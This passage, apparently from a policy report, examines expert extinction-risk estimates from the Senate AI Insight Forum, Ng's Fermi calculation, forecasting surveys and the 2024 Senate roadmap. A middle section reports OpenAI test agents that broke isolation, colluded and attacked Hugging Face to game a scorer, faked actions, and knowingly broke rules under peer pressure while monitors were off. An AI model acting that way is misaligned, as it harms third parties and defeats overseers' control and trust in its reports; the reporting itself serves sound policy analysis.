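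The new policy defines what would count as dangerous more specifically than Kaplan's statement did. One threshold is AI that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Another is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also wrote that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer has adequately argued that its system is safe, which is closer to what Russell and Bengio asked for in 2023 than to self-regulation.

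OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, twelve days after the forum. It included a threshold of the kind Mądry had promised. OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk, once precautions were in place, scored "high" or below rather than "critical". OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025.

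## Why did other participants doubt those catastrophes or put them second?

Six participants in the eighth forum either doubted the catastrophes that Bengio, Bourgon and Russell described or thought Congress should deal with something else first. Ng and Casado found extinction implausible and thought that fear of it was already doing harm. Omaar held a milder version of this view. Haven, Bell and Cummings wanted senators to start with the people AI was already hurting, though they did not deny that AI could cause a huge disaster.

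The two positions lead to different laws. Ng and Casado opposed new rules on AI models themselves, while Haven wanted enforceable rules and thought they would also help against later dangers.

### Fear as the danger

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) told senators that he had talked to many of the leading people who worry about extinction and still didn't see how AI could cause it. He thought most of their arguments amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove it won't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find humanity and wipe it out. Ng therefore put the burden of proof on those who predict the disaster, whereas Russell and Bengio had put it on the developer.

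Ng said some students were staying out of AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction, and that the same fear might lead political leaders with little time for AI to spend it on the wrong risks. He gave no figures for either claim. The forums are mild evidence against the second, since the hosts gave one of the nine sessions to catastrophe and several to products already in use.

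Ng used his comparison with electric motors to argue against regulating the models themselves. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can run a dangerous medical device or equipment in a bioweapons laboratory, so in his view it makes sense to regulate medical devices and weapons instead of motors. He objected to the White House's recent executive order because it used the amount of computation behind a model as a sign of risk. One weakness of the comparison is that a bigger motor does the same thing with more force, whereas a more advanced language model can do things an earlier one couldn't, as Casagrande had found when he tested simulated older versions.

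In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) worried that alarm would lead Congress to restrict open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that open-source software is secure because thousands of people search the code for flaws. He said restrictions would also hurt university researchers, most of whom can't afford to build large models. And he argued that if rules slowed American companies, China would gain military strength and influence over how the world uses AI.

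Casado's case for security depends on a claim that was not true in 2023. He wrote that the industry had recently solved the "blackbox" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model reaches its conclusions. Bourgon told the same senators that anyone who looks inside a model sees only trillions of numbers. Programmers can read ordinary open-source code line by line, but nobody could read a large model that way. Outsiders can still test an open model and find faults, so part of Casado's argument holds.

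Omaar did not go nearly as far as Ng. She used the particle accelerator comparison to warn against panic, but also wrote that the absence of a catastrophe in that case was no reason to ignore risks or do without oversight. She also described how AI could lead to disaster without a rogue system or a terrorist. Nuclear powers deter each other partly because each expects the other to be able to strike back. An AI system that could assess an enemy's retaliatory weapons might weaken that deterrence and make nuclear war much more likely.

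She proposed a research institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it, and plan whom to notify if anyone built it. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report what companies did not. The institute would be fairly cheap and wouldn't require anyone to believe that AGI is close. But for someone who shares Bourgon's fears, detecting AGI once it exists would be too late.

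### Ng's estimate, step by step

Ng complained that the fears were vague and wanted people to replace them with a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks an unfamiliar question into parts. They would list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. His example is the only detailed calculation of a probability of doom known from the forum's papers.

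He imagined people asking a leading AI system to reduce carbon emissions, and the system deciding that the best way is to wipe out humanity. The table gives his reasons and figures for the next 100 years. The last column contains more pessimistic figures, invented to show how much the answer depends on the figures chosen.

| What has to happen | Why Ng thought it unlikely | Ng's figure | Pessimistic figure |
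|---|---|---|---|
| A top AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves killing everyone | Advanced systems already know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm | Under 0.1% | 10% |
| Other leading AI systems don't raise the alarm or stop it | Companies, universities and society are getting better at identifying AI risks | Under 1% | 50% |
| The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone | Safeguards protect nuclear weapons, and killing every last person probably requires making Earth uninhabitable | Under 1% | 20% |
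| All three | | Under 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

Ng pointed out that a risk of one in 10 million per century would mean extinction from this cause about once in a billion years. He meant the calculation only as an illustration, but it is still worth testing because he believed the risk was tiny whatever the exact figure.

The multiplication is right only if the later figures take the earlier steps for granted:

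P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here A is the system going rogue, B is the others failing to stop it, and C is the system gaining the means to kill everyone. The probability of B is therefore the chance that other AI systems would fail to stop a top system that has already gone rogue. If it went rogue because of a flaw in how developers train AI, systems trained in the same way might share the flaw. A system that has got past all the others is also probably very capable, so it is more likely than an average system to obtain a weapon. Ng's reasons are about AI in general, not these cases. Keeping his 0.1% for A but using 50% for B and 20% for C gives one in 10,000, a thousand times his result.

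His reason for the 0.1% has another problem. It describes the AI systems of 2023, but the figure has to cover every top system that anybody builds for a century. Suppose companies build 100 of them, each with an independent 0.1% chance of going rogue in this way. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10%, which is the pessimistic figure in the table.

The chain also describes only one route to extinction. Ng acknowledged that he had assumed the rogue system would be one of the best in the world. His system also has to choose a goal that involves killing people, whereas the systems in Russell's and Bengio's stories might kill people only for being in the way. Other routes would each need their own chain, and adding them can only raise the total probability of extinction.

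Ng discussed a biological attack separately, comparing a chatbot's help with its advice on winning an Olympic medal, which may be sensible without making a medal much easier to win. The 2025 laboratory trial fits this comparison well, since almost all the beginners failed with or without language models.

A very small result is also fragile in a way that a moderate one isn't. Imagine that Ng was 99% sure his reasoning was sound, and that if it was not, the true risk was 10%. The possibility of error alone would then contribute

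0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

or one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the figure he calculated. These numbers are invented too, but it is hard to be so sure of three guesses about an unprecedented technology that the chance of a mistake stops mattering.

One in 100 may not be right, since nobody has better evidence for 10%, 50% and 20% than Ng had for his figures. But estimating each step separately has advantages over giving a single number in thirty seconds. It shows where people disagree, such as on how often AI systems will go wrong or how well nuclear weapons are guarded, and engineers can work on whichever step looks weakest. It also guards against the common mistake of judging a detailed story likely when it needs several unlikely things to happen together. The same method would improve Bourgon's argument, which left out how extinction would happen.

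Although Ng considered extinction by AI very unlikely, he proposed more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to list possible AI disasters, set out the steps that could lead to each, and estimate the odds. He also wrote that anyone who studies how AI might increase some catastrophic risks must consider how it decreases others, such as pandemics and climate change.

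### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Something like a small version of Ng's first two steps took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software when run as AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

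These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI gave them access to the agents' records but set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to another AI model, which made mistakes.

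The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer and searched Hugging Face's systems for clues. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack did not improve their scores.

Ng thought a rogue system was unlikely because AI already knew what people wanted. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the group. In an example from OpenAI, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and stopped, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An AI system can therefore know a rule and still break it, which removes much of the support for Ng's 0.1% estimate.

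But breaking into a company's computers to pass a test is very different from choosing a goal that involves killing everyone. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The investigators' remit did not include whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had run the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make attacks of this kind more than 100 times less likely.

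The evidence on Ng's second step is mixed. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. A few refused, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. The problem with treating Ng's steps as independent is that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same model, so they were likely to share its faults.

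Still, this was not a fair test of Ng's idea, which relied on other leading AI systems watching for trouble, because none was watching here. OpenAI had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. People did not do much better at first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack a week later.

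Neither report contains evidence on Ng's third step, the means to kill everyone. The agents obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data, nothing close to nuclear weapons. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models could now cause a real loss of control. That is a reason to take the first two steps more seriously than Ng did, but the probability of extinction remains almost as uncertain as before.

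The attack undermines Ng's advice on regulation more than his arithmetic. He had defined an AI system that a company is still testing in its data center as technology, and he advised government to leave technology alone until somebody turns it into a product. The model behind most of the attack was at this stage, and OpenAI never intended to release it. A rule for medical devices or banking software could not have stopped the attack.

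The Hugging Face incident also complicates Ng's view of cybersecurity. He thought AI that exposes weaknesses would mostly help defenders, who can then repair them, except when an attacker has much better AI than its target, such as a hostile government attacking a regional bank. Hugging Face is an AI company, yet the agents found flaws in its systems that nobody had known about.

### Who gains from new rules

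Ng argued that large companies stoke fear of AI to obtain rules that burden their rivals, a form of regulatory capture. A license or a long safety report costs about the same for any company, so one with thousands of employees can easily absorb the expense, while a start-up may give up. Ng called the strategy an attempt to "pull up the ladder" and thought companies that would rather not compete with free open-source software had a particular reason to try it.

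He had been making this case elsewhere that autumn. At a conference covered in the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit 2023* (2023), he said he had not expected to spend so much of 2023 persuading governments not to outlaw open-source software. He warned that if the lobbyists succeeded, there would be "a lot of losers and a tiny number of winners".

Casado expected large companies to exploit any rules that resulted from the alarm, though he did not accuse them of causing it. He placed control of AI by a few large corporations "among the most dangerous risks for the American people". Bengio also feared concentrated power but opposed open release, which Casado saw as the solution.

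Attendees told Miller that the group at the forum quickly dismissed the theory of regulatory capture, but they did not say who objected or on what grounds. As Miller described it, the theory holds both that regulation could stifle innovation and that companies such as OpenAI want it to keep others out. The group may have rejected the accusation against OpenAI, whose head of preparedness was present, without rejecting the worry about innovation.

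Some people who wanted more regulation also feared industry capture. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, commented on the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. She saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and expected rules that would further entrench the industry's interests, according to AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited But Meaningful Progress*. Unlike Ng, who concluded that governments should leave the technology alone, Kak concluded that they should stop letting companies set the terms.

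The accusation is only one item in Ng's list of reasons why people exaggerate, and his doubts about extinction don't depend on it. It is more useful as advice on how to write a law. Ng suggested stricter requirements for services that reach more people, because a company whose chatbot talks to 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100 users and can better afford the paperwork. This would protect small companies, but it would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which had no public users.

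### Present harms as a starting point

*Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023) began with harms AI was already causing Americans, including racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing. Haven accepted that a doomsday scenario was a risk but did not want it to distract Congress from these harms. Her institute, Data & Society (2023), reported the next day that she had stressed the same point to senators in the session.

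She said that claims about future catastrophes are "unprovable and unfalsifiable", meaning that no evidence could show them to be true or false. She also said that the politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people and cities, and that there was no comparable evidence for AI.

The comparison was accurate in 2023, but she overstates it when she says the claims can't be tested. Extinction can't be observed in time to legislate, but researchers can check many of the steps toward it, such as whether a model breaks out of its test environment. The attack on Hugging Face was evidence of this kind. Ng's method would also help, because it separates the steps people can test from those they can only guess at.

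Haven's more original argument is that laws against present harms would also help deal with later ones. She wanted Congress to require testing before companies deploy a system, regular reporting, and human involvement in important decisions. A regulator that had learned to enforce these requirements for software that screens job applicants or patients would already have the staff and legal powers when a more dangerous system appeared. She pointed out that researchers had learned how AI might help create poisons because they could test it. Rules on disclosing training data could also help developers remove instructions for chemical weapons.

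Haven particularly emphasized the option not to use AI. If tests find a system unsafe, ineffective or in violation of people's rights, she argued, its owner should have to stop using it. She called this an "irreplaceable policy lever" for anyone worried about existential threats as well.

She also thought the word "alignment" was too narrow, because a system can do exactly what its developer wants and still serve a bad purpose or put a company's profits ahead of the public. She wanted Congress to require developers to consult the people a system affects, from its design to its retirement, even where this conflicted with business interests. She did not explain how a company should decide when those people disagree with one another.

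Bell was more open than Haven to the idea of an AGI catastrophe. In *AI Insight Forum Statement*, he called choosing between near-term and long-term risks a "false choice" and wrote that AGI might be another doomsday scenario, one growing more plausible as computer chips improve. His organization consulted the Future of Life Institute, which had published the March letter, on long-term safeguards. But he complained that wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, directed money toward distant risks and away from groups fighting discrimination by algorithms.

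Bell thought that a collapse of democracy should also count as a doomsday scenario. He feared it might happen if nobody dealt with biased algorithms, unaligned AI and the "digital sweatshops" where badly paid workers sort data and moderate content for AI companies. These are serious problems, but he did not explain how they would bring down a democracy, so the complaint Ng made about extinction also applies to Bell's claim.

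Cummings wanted companies and regulators to consider what she called "data trauma", the lasting harm people suffer when an algorithm profiles them or denies them a service based on records that reflect past discrimination. In *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2023), she proposed that audits look for this harm and involve the communities it affects. She did not say how an auditor would measure it. She called fantasies of destruction part of a "doomsday script", but she also asked how to prepare for large-scale risks and doomsday scenarios, so she was not dismissing them.

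People who fear loss of control can answer all three with Bourgon's point that the old playbook won't work for general AI systems. Ordinary regulation depends on learning from failures. For example, when a hospital's software makes errors, patients complain and the regulator makes the company fix the software. If people lose control of a system, they may not get the chance to fix it, and a right to stop using it does little good once the system can resist.

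Testing also depends on honest results. In 2026, Wijk and colleagues found that around 7% of the agent records they examined contained actions the agents had faked. All the faking they found was small-scale, and the agents did it to learn how to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But a regulator who relies on tests, as Haven proposed, would have to make sure the system can't tamper with them.

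Haven's case for building institutions early still holds despite this objection, because a regulator with experience and legal powers would be better placed to check a dangerous system than an agency Congress created in an emergency. Some OpenAI staff noticed an agent using a message board and getting unauthorized internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A reporting rule like the one Haven wanted might have alerted a regulator in time, if it had covered models a company never meant to release.

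## How much can probabilities gathered in this way tell a legislator?

Senators could learn from the answers to Schumer's question how widely seventeen people disagreed, but not how likely a catastrophe was. The answers also gave them no help in choosing a law to prevent one. Part of the difficulty is that there are no past AI catastrophes to count, but much of it came from how Schumer asked. Researchers who have put similar questions to larger groups have avoided several of the problems.

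### No event, date or condition

As far as the published accounts show, Schumer did not define doom, set a deadline or tell participants whether to assume that somebody builds AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that suggests how much the deadline and the assumption matter. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding forecasting records. This time it asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years.

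The table gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A typical expert could therefore answer "0.08%" or "10%", figures 125 times apart, without changing their mind about anything.

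The choice of event matters too. The institute's definition excludes a permanent AI takeover that everyone survives, but includes a disaster from which most people recover.

Individual researchers still give figures that nobody can compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two examples from that year. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's overall figure could still be lower than Irving's if he thinks regulation is very likely.

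### What a change of wording does

In the autumn of 2023, shortly before or during the forums' busiest weeks, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences the year before. It gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions to find out how much the wording changed the answers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Three versions were about extinction, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported the results in the peer-reviewed paper on the survey.

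| What might happen | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the estimated probability of extinction from that cause should not be higher than the estimate for AI advances in general. Yet its median is twice as high. Mentioning a particular cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

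The doubling also makes the change in answers look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once half of them say 10% or more. The share who said 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%.

For another question, all respondents were told to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". They gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, a mean probability of 9%. The mean answer to the first question in the table was 16.2%, even though respondents were not told to assume such powerful AI. Having to leave room for the other four outcomes probably lowered the 9% figure.

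Asking people to divide 100% among the possible outcomes would also have made clear what p(hope) meant. In the survey, 64% of people gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad one. Reporting only their p(doom) would make many of these people sound like pessimists.

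Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Survey respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of how AI Impacts framed the extinction question. A person who would never have mentioned extinction may write down 5% when a researcher asks for a number. But the three versions of the question and the five-outcome question all produced medians of 5% or 10%, so the choice among them does not explain the result. The researchers warned that AI experts are not forecasting experts, and that their predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

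### Who answers, and who is listening

Who is surveyed can affect the result far more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put almost the same extinction question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and their median fell between 40% and 60%. The most likely explanation is that people worried about AI are more willing to attend such an event. The survey also differed in that it offered ranges to choose from, added the word "unimpeded" to the question and took place more than two years later.

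The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, compared kinds of expertise directly. The participants forecast alone at first, then argued in teams and could revise their figures. The organizers recruited 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 people who study existential risk in general. They asked a narrower question than AI Impacts did, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give these medians, with 95% confidence intervals:

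| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts know the technology better, but the superforecasters have shown that they can assign sensible probabilities to uncertain events. However, their record comes mostly from questions that could be settled within a year or two, so it may not carry over to a question about 2100. People who study existential risk gave the highest figure, and some of them probably chose that career because they already thought the risk was high.

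Schumer and his colleagues chose their guests to represent different interests and opinions. That works well for a debate, but it is a poor way to measure what experts think. With only seventeen people, a single invitation can decide the result. If nine say 20% and eight say 1%, the median is 20%. If the hosts replace one of the nine with somebody who says 1%, the median falls to 1%.

The participants also heard one another's answers. Psychologists have found that people's estimates shift toward a number they have just heard, an effect called anchoring, so the first speaker may have influenced everyone after them. A participant might also have given a more moderate answer to avoid looking foolish in front of famous colleagues. Company employees had a reason to avoid high numbers, which would have meant telling senators that their company's own product might kill everyone, while activists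 had the opposite incentive. No account shows that any of this happened, but a secret ballot would have prevented most of it.

Some people declined to answer. If they did so because they were very uncertain, the remaining answers made the group seem more confident than it was.

### Numbers without reasons or scores

At thirty seconds each, participants could hardly explain how they had reached their figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that this matters, because the experts it surveyed were often highly skilled in machine learning but had come across few of the basic ideas in AI safety. The paper notes that published figures run from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). A senator who hears "zero" would want to know whether the speaker has found a mistake in the argument that humans could lose control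 of AI, or has never heard it.

Nobody can score the answers either. The usual method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe occurs, a person who said 5% gets

(0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

and a person who said 50% gets 0.25. This would reveal the better forecaster over a hundred separate events, but it proves little about one, because something with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. If the event is extinction, nobody will be there to do the scoring when it occurs.

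In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk complained that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. She is right that p(doom) isn't measured the way an aircraft engine's failure rate is. But an expert who says "quite likely" has no more data, and listeners are even less able to tell what the expert means.

Researchers can score forecasts of AI progress, which matter because the danger depends partly on how quickly AI improves. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers thought it would take about 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics. Less than three years later, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that people were already using AI to answer problems that had gone unsolved for decades. This suggests that many of the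 researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but it does not quite prove the forecast wrong, because the survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, which is harder than most.

### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, but the previous one had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of the recipients replied, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

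The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. As with the different wordings, the median exaggerates the change, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of people gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% the year before.

The range of opinion hardly suggests a field that has made up its mind. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

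Portfolio lists further reasons for caution. The AI Impacts survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. And a person can assign a high probability to extinction without it being their main worry. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% or fewer thought the same about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

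The Forecasting Research Institute's panel fixes more of the problems with Schumer's question. It defines the event, sets dates, states how fast AI is assumed to improve and collects written reasons. For 2100, the median expert gave the event a 10% chance if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The 10% matches the median in the AI Impacts survey, but the two figures describe different events.

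Even this panel has had trouble with wording. The institute asked members what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The average expert expected 23% to say so. The institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress and was corrected after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement. Senators remembering a spoken answer weeks later are even more likely than professional forecasters to lose track of what was asked.

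### Is it a decision problem?

Russell had a point when he called doom a decision problem instead of a probability. The chance of disaster depends partly on what senators do, which makes a single p(doom) hard to use. But senators can't choose between laws without some idea of how much each would reduce the danger.

Imagine that Congress has three options, with invented costs in arbitrary units. A catastrophe would cost 1,000. A law requiring safety tests would cost 1, mostly in delays and paperwork, and remove a fifth of the risk. A ban on building more powerful AI would cost 100, because of the medicines and growth people would miss, and remove four-fifths of the risk. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without a new law, the expected costs are:

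- no new law: 1,000*p*
- safety tests: 1 + 800*p*
- a ban: 100 + 200*p*

The table shows these costs for three values of *p*, with the cheapest option in each row in the last column.

| *p* | No new law | Safety tests | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.8 | 100.2 | No new law |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 110 | Safety tests |
| 50% | 500 | 401 | 200 | Ban |

If senators are only deciding whether to require tests, 5% and 50% lead to the same choice, because the tests are worth their cost whenever *p* is above 0.5%. Two senators who disagree tenfold about the danger can vote for the same bill. The number starts to matter when a ban is also possible. A ban is better than tests only if

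100 + 200*p* < 1 + 800*p*

which means that *p* must be above 16.5%.

In this example, all the odds that Bourgon called unacceptable, from a coin flip to Russian roulette, would justify a ban, though Russian roulette would only just do so. But his actual answer, "somewhere in the double digits", could also mean 10%, which would not justify one. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is too low to justify even the tests.

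The result also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Somebody who counts all the people who would never be born might rate extinction a thousand times worse, at 1,000,000 units. A ban would then be best whenever *p* was above about one in 6,000, so 5% and 50% would again lead to the same choice. People can therefore agree on the probability and still want different laws. AI Impacts' fourth survey is a real example of how little a probability settles. The median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, but when AI Impacts asked what pace of AI development would make researchers most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed, according to Portfolio.

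This arithmetic requires an estimate of how much each law reduces the risk. If *p* is 5%, the chance of catastrophe is 4% with tests and 1% with a ban. A senator needs all three figures, but Schumer asked for only one. It isn't clear which one he got, because a participant may have given a low p(doom) because they expected governments to step in. According to a remark published with Hanania's essay, many optimistic forecasts must already allow for this. Using such a forecast to argue against regulation would be circular.

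Russell could reply that nobody knows these conditional probabilities either, which is largely true. But his own proposal, to require proof of safety before release, depends on a judgment that it would prevent enough harm to be worth the delay. Stating that judgment as a number would let other people question it.

Researchers have begun to ask for probabilities in this form. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately and can then revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. Its 272 experts estimated the chance, over the next five years, of catastrophic harm such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of such harm from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. With practical precautions, only five kinds remained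 above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The threshold for these harms is far below extinction, but a legislator can do more with separate estimates for business as usual and for precautions than with a single p(doom).

### What the question achieved, and a better one

The question was a fairly good way to start a discussion. Each participant had to take a position, or openly decline to, before the debate began. Senators could see within minutes that no expert in the room spoke for the whole field, and the later surveys suggest the same of AI researchers generally.

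The question also made human extinction a subject that a Senate leader could raise without embarrassment. Bourgon told Miller he was encouraged that people were taking the subject seriously enough to discuss it at the forum. The forum's title had already mentioned doomsday scenarios, so the question was only partly responsible.

To learn more, the hosts could have put a different question in the invitation and asked for the answer in each written statement:

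> What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI causes (a) the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period, or (b) a permanent loss of human control over AI, even if few people die? Give both figures under each of three assumptions: that Congress passes no new law on AI, that it requires independent safety tests before release, and that the leading countries stop building more powerful systems. Give a range for each figure and your main reason. What could we observe within two years that would make you halve or double your answer?

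The hosts could then have shared the answers anonymously, spent the two hours on the largest disagreements and asked for revised figures at the end. Participants would still have been guessing about 2050, but senators could have compared the guesses with one another and with the laws they were considering. By December 2025, they could also have checked which of the expected signs had appeared.

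## What did the Senate's May 2024 roadmap keep from the forums?

The four hosts published their roadmap on 15 May 2024, just over five months after the eighth forum. They kept the worried participants' interest in testing powerful AI systems, and they asked Senate committees to find out how likely AGI is. They left out every probability estimate, along with the licenses, chip registry and off-switches that participants had proposed.

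### Advice with a price attached

The roadmap is the four hosts' advice to the committees that draft bills, so it changed no law. Their recommendations fill sixteen pages under eight headings, one for each forum after the first. An appendix lists the participants and summarizes each session in a paragraph.

Most of the roadmap's recommendations "encourage" a committee to "consider" or "explore" something, and some are weaker. For example, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted committees to evaluate "whether there is a need for best practices" on how far to automate a given task. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a line-by-line review of the roadmap, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that there is such a need and gave launching nuclear weapons as an example.

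The hosts were much more definite about money. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, and to reach that level "as soon as possible". They took the figure from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that Eric Schmidt had chaired. According to the hosts' summary of the second forum, the commission recommended $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after. They wrote that everyone at that forum agreed the government should spend at least this much.

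The roadmap sets a target of $32 billion a year, with emergency funding to fill the gap between current spending and the target. Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, called the money a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding", which sounds like a single payment. Defense spending would be additional, and Schumer said it might need a similar amount, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

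The hosts listed many things the money should pay for, including chip research, computing resources for universities and the new AI Safety Institute, but gave no amounts, so safety research might get a large share or almost nothing. Their list of research topics for "trustworthy AI" covers transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security. The word "alignment" appears nowhere in the roadmap, although Schumer had ended the eighth forum by calling for the government to help alignment research happen quickly.

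### Judging systems by what they can do

The chapter that came out of the eighth forum is less than two pages long. It begins by encouraging companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". Russell and Bengio had wanted developers to prove to a regulator that a system is safe, but under the roadmap the industry would write the standards and nobody would enforce them.

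The hosts did make one real choice, about which AI systems should count as dangerous enough for stricter rules. They preferred to go by capability, meaning what tests show a system can do, rather than by size, such as the amount of computation used in training, or by use, as Ng recommended when he compared AI to electric motors. Under this approach, a small model that could help design a pathogen would face close scrutiny even if its developer sold it as a study aid. The policies Kaplan and Mądry had described to the senators also tied precautions to dangerous capabilities, so at least two of the leading companies were already familiar with the approach.

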